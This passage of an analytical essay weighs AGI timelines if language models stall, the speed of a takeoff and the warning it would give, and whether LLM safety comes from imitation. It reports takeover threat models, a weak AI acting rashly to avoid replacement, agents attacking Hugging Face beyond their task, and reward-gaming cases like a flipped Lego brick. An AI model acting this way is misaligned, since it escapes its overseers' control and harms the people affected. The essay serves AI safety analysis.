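However, an AI might cause a catastrophe without taking control. One commenter on yrimon's essay argues that humanity's existing weapons are dangerous enough, since an AI might only have to trick a missile crew with faked video. yrimon adds that a weak system could have a reason to act rashly, because it stands to lose everything when its developers replace it, unless it can make sure that its successor will share its goals. These arguments deserve to be taken seriously, but nothing that happened in 2026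 comes close to testing them. The closest case to the missile crew scenario was an attempt to deceive a software maintainer, who saw through it. This is weak evidence about what would happen with a more capable model or a less careful target.

The 2026 record gives no good reason to think that language models could take lasting control. Someone defending the reassuring inference can therefore still rely on a narrower premise, that AI must reach AGI before it can take control. That may well be true, but it is no reason to worry less about misuse or more attacks like those of July, and how far it should reduce worry about control depends on when AGI arrives.

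## Turn the claim into a range of dates

People who make the off-ramp claim seldom give a date. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tries to work one out in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants the sceptics that AGI needs a breakthrough as big as the transformer, or even as big as deep learning itself. He then estimates how long that will take, using only how long ago the last such breakthrough came.

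### Alexander's rule

Alexander relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably go on for about as long as it already has. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so he expects another advance of that size in about nine years. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so he expects another advance of that size in about sixteen. He also gives a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years, and the same chance of a deep-learning-sized one within five. These 25% figures matter most to his argument, because a breakthrough with a one in four chance of arriving by about 2030 is hard to call distant.

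He doesn't show where the figures come from, but the derivation is short. Think of the gap between one advance and the next as a line of unknown length, and suppose that today is a random point on it. Let *a* be the number of years since the last advance. We will wait more than *t* further years only if the whole gap is longer than *a* + *t*, which means that we have covered less than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of it so far. Every point on the line is equally likely, so the chance of that is the fraction itself:

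P(wait longer than *t*) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The chance that the advance hasn't arrived after *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). This is one half when *t* = *a*, so the median wait is *a* years. It is three quarters when *t* = *a*/3, so the 25th percentile is *a*/3 years. If *a* = 9, the median is nine years and the 25th percentile is three. If *a* = 16, they are sixteen years and a little over five.

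The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott tried this reasoning at the Berlin Wall in 1969. As the physicist Carlton Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Gott assumed that he was in the middle half of the Wall's history, so it would stand for between a third and three times as long as it already had. The Wall was eight years old, which gave a range of about 3 to 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

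The same formula also follows from a model that looks more like research. Suppose that a breakthrough has the same chance of arriving every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year without one is then evidence that the chance is low. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) works this out for a yearly rate *k* that is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum *K*. At a known rate, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−*kt*). Averaged over the possible rates, it approaches 1/(*Kt*) as time passes. The chance of waiting *t* more years after already waiting *a* years is the ratio of two such terms, which is again *a*/(*a* + *t*). So the estimated wait can grow even if researchers are progressing as fast as before.

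The formula makes a near date plausible, but it also gives a lot of probability to distant ones. With *a* = 9, there is a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81.

### Changing the assumptions

The result depends heavily on which past advance one counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early neural network, and two recent additions to language models. Applying his rule to each of them in 2026 gives:

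| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| RLHF and chatbots (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

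A sceptic therefore needs to decide how big the missing piece is before the rule can give a date. Someone who thinks language models only need a better form of memory belongs near the top of the table. LeCun and Sutton, who hold the architecture claim, fit best in the transformer row.

AGI might also need more than one advance. If it needs two transformer-sized advances and they are independent, the chance that both arrive within five years is 0.36 × 0.36, or about 13%. If nobody could start looking for the second until the first had arrived, and the second search followed the same formula, the chance would be about 8%. Two such advances are unlikely to be fully independent, because more researchers and cheaper computing would bring both closer. That would raise the chance somewhat.

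An invention also takes time to reach full use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. If a successor took as long, someone would have to invent it within four years for it to be in use within nine, which cuts the chance of that from 50% to 31%. Alexander replies that developers spent most of those five years scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, a leading company could quickly give it enough computing power to train a network the size of a human brain. This reply is good if the successor is another large neural network that runs well on the same chips, but weaker if the successor has to learn from a robot's experience, which companies would first have to collect.

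These variations give a rough range of dates. For a transformer-sized advance with no lag, there is a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2035. For a deep-learning-sized advance with a five-year lag, the dates are 2036 and 2047. Alexander writes that his 25th percentile of three to five years is about as long as people who believe in LLMs expect AGI to take, but this compares an early date in one forecast with the central date in another. On his own figures, if the sceptics are right about LLMs, AGI will probably come later than the enthusiasts expect, though it isn't safe to count on that.

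### Whether the rule applies to AI at all

In a second paper with the same title, Caves (2008) argues that Gott's reasoning works only when you don't know how old the thing is. If you observe many gaps at random moments, you will be in the first half of the gap about half the time. But once you know that a particular gap has lasted nine years, your forecast should depend on how long such gaps tend to last, and assuming you observed it at a random moment doesn't help you estimate that. The formula is then correct only if you have no idea of the relevant time scale.

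In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department, six of them more than ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died. Gott's *Space Longevity* reports that his 95% prediction held for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders who were in power on one day in May 1993. Caves can accept this result, since he agrees that the formula works across a large sample chosen without regard to age, but he objects to using it on one case whose age you know, as Alexander does.

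For AI breakthroughs, though, it is hard to name a time scale to use instead of the formula. On Alexander's list, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from modern deep learning, but only seven separate modern deep learning from the transformer. In 1980 the rule would have given a median wait of 13 years for the next landmark and a 30% chance of a wait of 30 years or more. The actual wait was 30 years. In 2016 the rule would have given a one in seven chance of a new landmark within a year, and the transformer arrived in 2017. Neither outcome counts against the rule, but few outcomes could, because it spreads probability over such a wide range of dates.

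Alexander recommends the rule only as a default. In his companion post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he writes that the best way to forecast a trend is to understand the process behind it, and that Lindy's Law is for "conditions of true ignorance". His example is a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. You might expect another eruption in the next hour if the last was ten minutes ago, but not if it was 100,000 years ago. He also says he doesn't know what the probability distribution he is assuming means in the case of AI.

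The phrase "about as long again" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the median wait or the average wait, and Ord shows that the two can't both equal the age. Alexander's figures use the median, which gives a median wait of nine years for a transformer-sized advance. If the phrase refers to the average instead, the median wait falls to 3.7 years.

### Harder discoveries and more researchers

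Researchers may have already found the easy ideas, in which case the next breakthrough should take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, and that the two effects usually cancel out, so advances come at a roughly steady rate. In AI the number of researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems will increasingly help them. He therefore expects the next breakthrough sooner than Lindy's Law predicts, and calls the law "a useful upper bound" on the wait.

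Ord provides a way to put numbers on this. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough rises or falls as some power *b* of the time since the last one, the formula becomes (*a*/(*a* + *t*))^(*b* + 1). A constant chance means *b* = 0, which gives back Alexander's rule. For a transformer-sized advance, the extremes look like this:

- If the chance rises in proportion to time (*b* = 1) because the field is growing quickly, the median wait is 3.7 years and the 25th percentile is 1.4.
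- If it falls with the square root of time (*b* = −½) because ideas are getting harder faster than the field is growing, the median is 27 years and the 25th percentile is 7.

Lindy's Law is therefore an upper bound only if the growth of the field outpaces the growing difficulty. Alexander gives a reason to expect this but no evidence from AI breakthroughs. What the extra researchers work on also matters. He writes that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling LLMs still works. If so, much of the growth in AI research has gone into the approach that sceptics think won't lead to human-level AI.

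He sees this as a reason to expect little delay. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have, after which progress resumes from where it left off. Proposals exist, including LeCun's JEPA and Sutton's OaK, but nobody has shown that any of them works at the scale of today's language models, so "a few months" is a guess about how good they are.

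### Whether failure would be a reason to expect a long wait

A sceptic might also say that people expect AGI soon only because language models have succeeded. If these models can't lead to AGI, we should go back to the long estimates most people held before. Neuroscience, after all, is an old field and still hasn't explained how the brain learns.

One reply, from a participant in an online discussion of short timelines, is that computing is getting cheaper. The participant estimated that a training run using as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, costs about $200,000 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. If that is roughly right, a small group can now run experiments that no one could afford when earlier researchers were looking for the brain's methods. The same participant still gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving within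 ten years if progress with LLMs stalled. Alexander's rule gives a 53% chance of a transformer-sized advance in that time.

If language models fail, that would be evidence that AGI is harder than their early success suggested. Alexander's rule doesn't account for this because it uses only the date of the last advance. Such a failure would be a reason to put the chance of AGI somewhat lower than the rule suggests, but not near zero.

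In late 2025 Byrnes argued with a writer who put the chance of AGI within seven years, so by 2032, well below 0.1%. The writer thought that language models wouldn't get there, and that even if someone discovered the right paradigm soon, it was extremely unlikely to produce a working AGI by then. Byrnes agrees that LLMs won't scale to AGI, but asked the writer to imagine hearing a prediction in 2018 about a paradigm that amounted to little more than a paper or two. Within seven years, it would pass PhD qualifying exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That would have sounded absurd at the time, but language models did both within those seven years.

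The writer answered that after those seven years language models still weren't AGI, and that other comparisons suggest much longer times. Backpropagation, the method for training many-layered networks, dates from 1970 by the writer's count, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous, came 41 years later. Byrnes replied that the right paradigm might already be ten or more years old and have made steady progress that few people have noticed because it can't do anything impressive yet. He said he wouldn't have bothered to object to a figure like "less than 20%".

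Byrnes has the stronger argument. The writer conceded that nobody can rigorously estimate the time from the right idea to a working system, and called the uncertainty irreducible. That is hard to reconcile with a figure below one in a thousand. Under Alexander's rule, a chance that low for a new advance within seven years would require the last one to have come about 7,000 years ago. Someone could reach such a low figure by assuming, for example, three independent obstacles that each have a one in ten chance of being overcome in time, but they would have to name the obstacles and explain why they are independent. The writer's examples are much better evidence for a long median than for near certainty.

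### What sceptics and forecasters expect

Few of the sceptics who give dates put AGI in the far future. LeCun said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they are on a good path, which points to AGI in the 2030s or later. Sutton gave a 25% chance of "understanding the mind" within eight years of his 2022 research plan, though it isn't clear that understanding the mind would mean being able to build one. Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that no known way of improving LLMs will lead to AGI, but that few insights remain to be found. His rough guess is that AGI will take 5 to 15 years, arriving between 2030 and 2040. He also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might not hold. AI has since made fast progress in mathematics, so this caveat deserves more weight now.

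General forecasts are harder to compare because each is about a different event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

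The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project has since specified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions on two kinds of AI system. A "weakly general" system has to pass a fairly easy conversation test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. A "general" system has to pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car, so it needs a body of some kind.

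| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 (80% likely) | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

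The experts' dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance they give to that yields roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These chances are lower than the 33% and 54% from the slower version of Alexander's rule, which uses a deep-learning-sized advance and a five-year lag. This is odd because the experts could allow for language models succeeding, while the rule assumes they fail. The demanding definition may explain part of the difference, or the experts may think more than one advance is missing.

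They may also be too slow. The same survey asked experts to predict the longest software task an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. This is a reason to suspect the panel underestimates progress in software. Someone who accepts the off-ramp claim can reply that software tasks don't measure progress towards AGI, so this result has little bearing on the 2050 date.

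None of these forecasts assumes the off-ramp claim, so someone who thinks language models can't reach AGI can't simply adopt one. To them, the Automated Coder is a powerful tool that might arrive around 2028, and its importance depends on what AI researchers could do with it.

### Whether language models speed up the search

Language models already seem to do a large share of the work, judging by the companies' own figures. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made these ratings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks that would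 take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

The share of the work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster the work gets. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding about four times as fast on average. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, making it four times as fast makes the whole job 1.6 times as fast, while making it 1.2 times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.09 times as fast. If the search for a transformer-sized advance sped up by the same amount as the whole job, the chance of success within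 five years would rise from 36% to 47% in the first case and to 38% in the second.

Even that assumes that faster coding leads to faster discovery. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases aren't many, but the result fits the companies' description of their models as good assistants that need someone else to decide what is worth trying. A new paradigm depends on that decision.

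Forecasts of what comes next vary widely. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that more than 20 researchers cite tentative extrapolations according to which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. People also disagree about what would happen if AI could automate AI research. METR (2025) wrote that there are reasons to expect an economically transformative acceleration, but that others doubt the effect would be so dramatic. It gave this disagreement as a reason for running a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters with the Forecasting Research Institute.

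Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use their models to build better language models, which a sceptic may also think is the wrong goal, but they sell the same tools to everyone else, including people working on successors. A researcher with an unfashionable idea now needs fewer engineers to test it at a reasonable scale. LeCun has said that language models are smart at coding and mathematics, two of the main skills needed to try out a new learning algorithm. Anyone who agrees with him about that should expect the successor somewhat sooner than without language models, even if language models never contribute an original idea.

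## Estimate how much warning a new kind of AI would give

A successor that arrives in 2047 would leave two decades to prepare. But the most useful preparation is to test a weaker version of that successor, and one might not exist until the last few months. Byrnes expects almost no warning, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, expects a good deal more, even if the successor is very different from a language model.

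### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

The "foom" in Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* is an old nickname for a very fast takeoff, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. In the usual version, the system gets there by improving itself. Byrnes argues that takeoff would be sudden even without self-improvement.

Byrnes thinks the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us. Yet with this one design, humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple learning method can reach AGI, and that nobody has found it yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers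 of the cortex do.

He also guesses that a single gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, could train a human-level system from scratch with this method, using a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so this comes to 2 × 10^22, a fifteenth of the 3 × 10^23 sometimes estimated for a human brain over a lifetime. His estimate rests on his views about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the post. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

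Once the new method does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, Byrnes expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, over 0 to 2 calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

His reason is that language models became useful early by copying people, whereas a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself. Any obstacle that could keep such a system from superintelligence would probably also have kept it from using language or doing work that language models can't. He compares the system to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more. A human-level system could likewise be made larger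 and faster, and run as many copies. He doesn't rule out a single training run that goes from "irrelevant" to superintelligent within a week.

Byrnes expects few people to notice the new kind of AI before takeoff. He compares its status shortly before then to that of probabilistic programming today, a branch of AI with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. The new AI's developers wouldn't need revenue from customers to buy more chips, and their engineers would gain more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone deploys the new kind of AI, and he told Liron that he expects "catastrophe or utopia sooner than job loss".

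The brain is good evidence that a better learning method exists, but much weaker evidence that the method would run on a gaming GPU. It is also little help in estimating how long the final stage of development would take. If that stage took ten years, we would have plenty of warning even if the method were simple and needed little compute.

### Why nobody has found it yet

A cheap method far better than today's would be worth a fortune, so it is fair to ask why nobody has found it. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook a very profitable technology for years and then get huge gains from it all at once, but he gives examples of it happening, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, more arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also points out that nobody has claimed the million-dollar prize for proving the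 Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, yet the proof might still turn out to be short.

He again answers mainly by pointing to the brain. It learns by a method that researchers have failed to work out despite decades of effort and billions of dollars, so at least one important discovery remains to be made.

This is a good answer to someone who doubts there is anything left to find. But it doesn't show that researchers will find all of it at once, and Greenblatt thinks Byrnes should have considered a similar but stronger objection.

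### Greenblatt's case for weaker versions first

In a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt argues that someone will have a worse version of the new method before anyone has a complete one. He argues that this early version will be inefficient, so it will first be useful on a very large cluster of chips. He expects such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also thinks developers would probably combine the new method with language models, or train it partly on human text, to get useful results sooner.

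Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A device in her brain that made her repeat his words would only hinder her learning. He expects any system that relies on imitation to be no better than a language model. Greenblatt replies that the important question is whether developers can use human data somehow, even if the brain's own algorithm can't. The original AlphaGo supports his point, since it began by imitating human games and still went on to beat the best human players, although AlphaZero later did better without human games.

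Byrnes also challenges his critics to name something that would slow down the last stretch of development without preventing the first impressive results. Greenblatt answers that an early version might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that closing that gap would take time.

The amount of warning is hard to estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computation needed to train a model to an already achieved level is falling. Its central guess for the next year is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. If those rates continued, a thousandfold gap in computation would close in a little over two years at the central rate, or in 16 months to ten years across the interval.

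But these rates come from language models, and Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that much of the apparent progress has little to do with better learning algorithms. He estimates that, not counting the transformer, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. For example, nanochat, a small model, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the training cost. Byrnes attributes roughly a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to other optimisations. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises research he draws on, which found that most of the innovations tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold.

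Byrnes concludes that AI researchers quickly get close to the limits of any method they use, so a new method would leave little room for slow improvement. He calls this weak evidence, and it could also support Greenblatt, because slow progress might mean that improvements are hard to find. An inefficient first version could then stay inefficient for a long time. At Byrnes's rate of about 30% a year, a thousandfold gap would take 26 years to close.

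Another commenter argues that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful. So if the brain depends on, say, 20 separate innovations, a system with only some of them should still work, perhaps as an AGI that is extremely expensive or no more capable than an unskilled worker. Someone else replied that if you copy a steam engine piece by piece, it may do nothing until you add the last piece. Evolution does show that there is a gradual path, but researchers may not follow it.

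In 2019 a leading example of AI was MuZero, a game-playing program that combined RL with a learned world model. Attention then moved to language models, which work very differently. Greenblatt notes that this shift caused no huge break in measures such as benchmark scores, and he expects the same if the field moves back towards something like MuZero. But he also says the MuZero approach was never very useful for the tasks people cared about. The trend may have stayed smooth because the old method contributed so little to it.

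A more recent case fits his view better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Developers had added a new kind of training to language models, which sped up progress on systems that people could already test. This case doesn't show what would happen with a successor without a language model inside it.

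Greenblatt takes sudden jumps fairly seriously. In the comments he gave these estimates:

- 3% that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a larger group builds powerful AI.
- 10% that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress comes before AI can fully automate AI research, and 20% that one comes at some point before extreme superintelligence.
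- 65% that language models turn out to be the main route to AGI, if AGI arrives before 2035.

The 3% figure covers only the fastest part of Byrnes's range, so Greenblatt isn't giving Byrnes's whole view a 3% chance. It also allows for language models succeeding, so the numbers should be higher for someone who accepts the off-ramp claim. If all these jumps happened in the 35% of cases where language models aren't the main route, the 3% would become about 9% and the 10% about 29%.

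Greenblatt has the better argument that weaker versions of a new kind of AI will come first. He has less evidence that they will be around for long. How long they are around depends partly on hardware.

### What existing data centres would change

A new kind of AI would start with the data centres and specialists that companies had to assemble for language models. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the data centres would help it arrive early, but they also affect how much warning people would get.

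If Greenblatt is right about early versions, existing data centres would shorten the period in which people could study them. A system that needed 1,000 times a human lifetime's computation would take about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, or 15 times as many as GPT-4. Its developers could go almost straight to that size if the hardware already existed, instead of perhaps spending years building up to it while everyone could watch smaller versions improve. Greenblatt accepts that this could be fast if the data centres for language models were "just lying around".

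The effect of the extra chips depends on how much a system improves with more computation. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human's level to far above the best player. If a system matched a skilled human on ten chips, it would then need 300 to 3,000 to far surpass the best one, which a large AI company could provide at once. But he expects AI in general to gain less than AlphaZero did, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computation, compared with 2 to 4 in Go. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more computation, and hardware would again be a serious limit.

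If Byrnes is right, training this kind of AI would hardly require data centres, because the computation that went into GPT-4 would be enough for 1,000 complete training runs. Once it was trained, he expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs at human speed. The first successful AI could therefore be copied into an enormous workforce before anyone had studied it for long.

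Idle hardware doesn't guarantee a jump, however. Alexander expects a new paradigm to continue progress from where language models stop, at the same rate. The idle chips might also be the wrong kind. One of Byrnes's readers argued that a brain-like network needs a vast number of long-distance connections, which GPUs handle badly. The reader's figures came from a chatbot and were largely unchecked. If a successor did need new chips, though, the wait for them would give people some extra warning.

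### Signs that would tell the two views apart

Both views predict that today's alternatives to language models will look unimpressive, so we would learn very little from a few quiet years. The evidence for Byrnes's view would mostly come late. His view would be weakened if a new kind of AI stayed clearly useful but well short of superintelligence for a long time.

| Sign | Whose view it supports | Time left to test and correct |
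|---|---|---|
| A new kind of AI does work that language models can't, but badly or at great cost, and improves slowly | Greenblatt | Probably years, with intermediate systems to test |
| Developers build the new method into language models, and progress speeds up without a jump | Greenblatt | Months to years, with tests on each version |
| The first impressive results need a giant cluster | Greenblatt | Perhaps a year or more before small groups can do the same, but less if costs fall quickly |
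| The first impressive results need only a few chips | Byrnes | Two years at most, and possibly only weeks |
| A new system goes from beginner to far above human level across many kinds of task, with little change except more training | Byrnes | Very little, since the next run may go further |
| A theory of the cortex leads to a simulation that can do difficult intellectual work | Byrnes | Up to two years, mainly for using tests prepared earlier |

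Some apparent signs are ambiguous. Byrnes allows that an early version of the successor might make money in robotics, so a good robot wouldn't refute him. Mass unemployment would be strong evidence against him if the successor caused it, but not if language models did, because his argument is about a different kind of AI.

Greenblatt expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, while Byrnes expects two years or less. A one-year takeoff would fit both estimates, but they expect that year to go very differently. Greenblatt expects people to be using intermediate systems, so they could find and correct faults before the next version. On Byrnes's figures, a single team could complete about 26 two-week training runs in a row, but most of the systems might be either too weak to teach the testers much or already too capable to test safely.

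Testing would also be harder if the system kept learning. It might fail a test of some dangerous skill and learn the skill a week later, so a reassuring result would soon be out of date. Byrnes thinks a team could choose to slow down only if it was far ahead and kept its method secret, and that even this would realistically gain months, not years. He also doesn't expect the new AI to help much with its own alignment, because an AI good enough to contribute could more easily invent superintelligence. He therefore wants researchers to have their alignment methods and sandbox tests ready while the new AI still seems irrelevant.

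## Find out which safety properties come from imitating human text

Current language models mostly do what their users mean, and Byrnes agrees with most alignment researchers that the models' niceness is probably not an act. If this good behaviour comes from imitating people, a successor that learns in some other way won't inherit it. Language models could lose it too, because developers increasingly train them to get results.

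### Why language models seem easier to align

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls imitative learning the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that human brains do nothing like it. A brain has no simple way to turn hearing a word into saying it, so people copy others only when they want to. For example, you are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does it, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained model copies without wanting anything. It picks up human habits and desires along with human skills, because all of these shaped the text, and people who are kind in that text are rarely scheming.

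Anthropic has a related theory called the persona selection model. According to the LessWrong post *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, the theory is that a pretrained network can simulate many kinds of writer, and later training picks out one character for it to play. This would explain why a few examples of helpfulness can make a model helpful in situations the examples never covered, and why a model that learned archaic bird names began answering other questions in Victorian prose. Worryingly, it also implies that training that makes the character bad in one respect could make it bad in others.

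Language models have two more apparent advantages: they understand instructions in their ordinary sense, and they can reason in words that people can read.

### The argument that language agents reduce the risk

Both advantages are central to *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, a 2023 paper by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. It discusses programs that call an LLM repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Each had a written life story, kept a record of what it observed, and used GPT-3.5 to turn its memories into a plan for the day. An agent called Sam Moore woke up intending to run in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours to vote for him, and anyone could read his stored goals to find out why.

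The paper contrasts this with older RL agents. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the brick over instead. Another agent learned to open chests in an environment with many chests and few keys. When researchers moved it to one with many keys and few chests, it collected keys for their own sake. With a language agent, you could write "put the red brick on top of the blue one" or explain what the keys are for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that this effectively removes the worry about specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. They add that people, or even weaker AI systems, could read the agent's plans and stop it if it started to seek power.

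The estimate of the effect on risk starts from figures by Joseph Carlsmith, who studies catastrophic risk from AI. Each probability in the table is conditional on AGI existing and on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | With a large reduction | With a smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some AGI meets inputs that make it seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
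| It permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The large reduction makes catastrophe 200 times less likely, which is much more than the "approximately one order of magnitude" given elsewhere in the paper. The smaller one makes it about five times less likely. Both reductions depend on people being able to find out what an agent is planning by reading its files. If people could no longer do this and the third step went back to 40%, the totals would rise to 0.5% and 3.7%.

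Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether a future LLM might have its own goals and insert them into the agent's plans. They argue that nobody tells the LLM that its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. Its weights also stay fixed, so it would have to store any long-term plan in a memory that people can read.

This was a reasonable reply in 2023, when developers built agents by wrapping a program around a chat model. Developers now train the models themselves to act as agents and reward them for finishing tasks. The paper anticipated some of this, warning that companies would invest more in RL if language agents performed worse than RL agents. It suggested keeping RL in separate modules for narrow tasks, but developers applied it to the language model itself.

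The Lego example shows that a language model knows what people mean by an instruction, but not that the model will act on that meaning when something else earns more reward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and carried it out anyway.

### How much of a model's ability comes from imitation

Random outputs would almost never form part of a skilful plan, so when an AI's output does, something must explain it. Byrnes says that for today's language models, 99% of the explanation is that people would produce that output in similar circumstances, and the other 1% is later training. He illustrates this with invented probabilities that a model correctly answers a request for a difficult proof.

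| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Share of the gain on a logarithmic scale | Share of the gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10^−50 | | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 95% | 0.3% |
| RLHF | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| RLVR | 30% | 3% | 97% |

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10^47, RLHF by 10 and RLVR by 30. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts the same, these are 47, 1 and about 1.5 powers of ten. The total is 49.5, so pretraining's share is 95%, not 99%.

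The difference matters little, because the share depends mostly on the length of the proof. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each token about a 1 in 100,000 chance, so its chance of producing a particular ten-token string is about 10^−50. For a 50-token string, the chance is about 10^−250. If the other probabilities stay the same, pretraining's share rises to 99%. A longer proof would bring it closer to 100%, although RL would do as much as before.

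The last column gives almost the opposite answer, which is also valid. The logarithmic scale shows where the ability to write the proof came from. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts after pretraining already has a 63% chance of finding the proof at least once in 1,000 attempts. The percentage points show why the finished model succeeds as often as it does.

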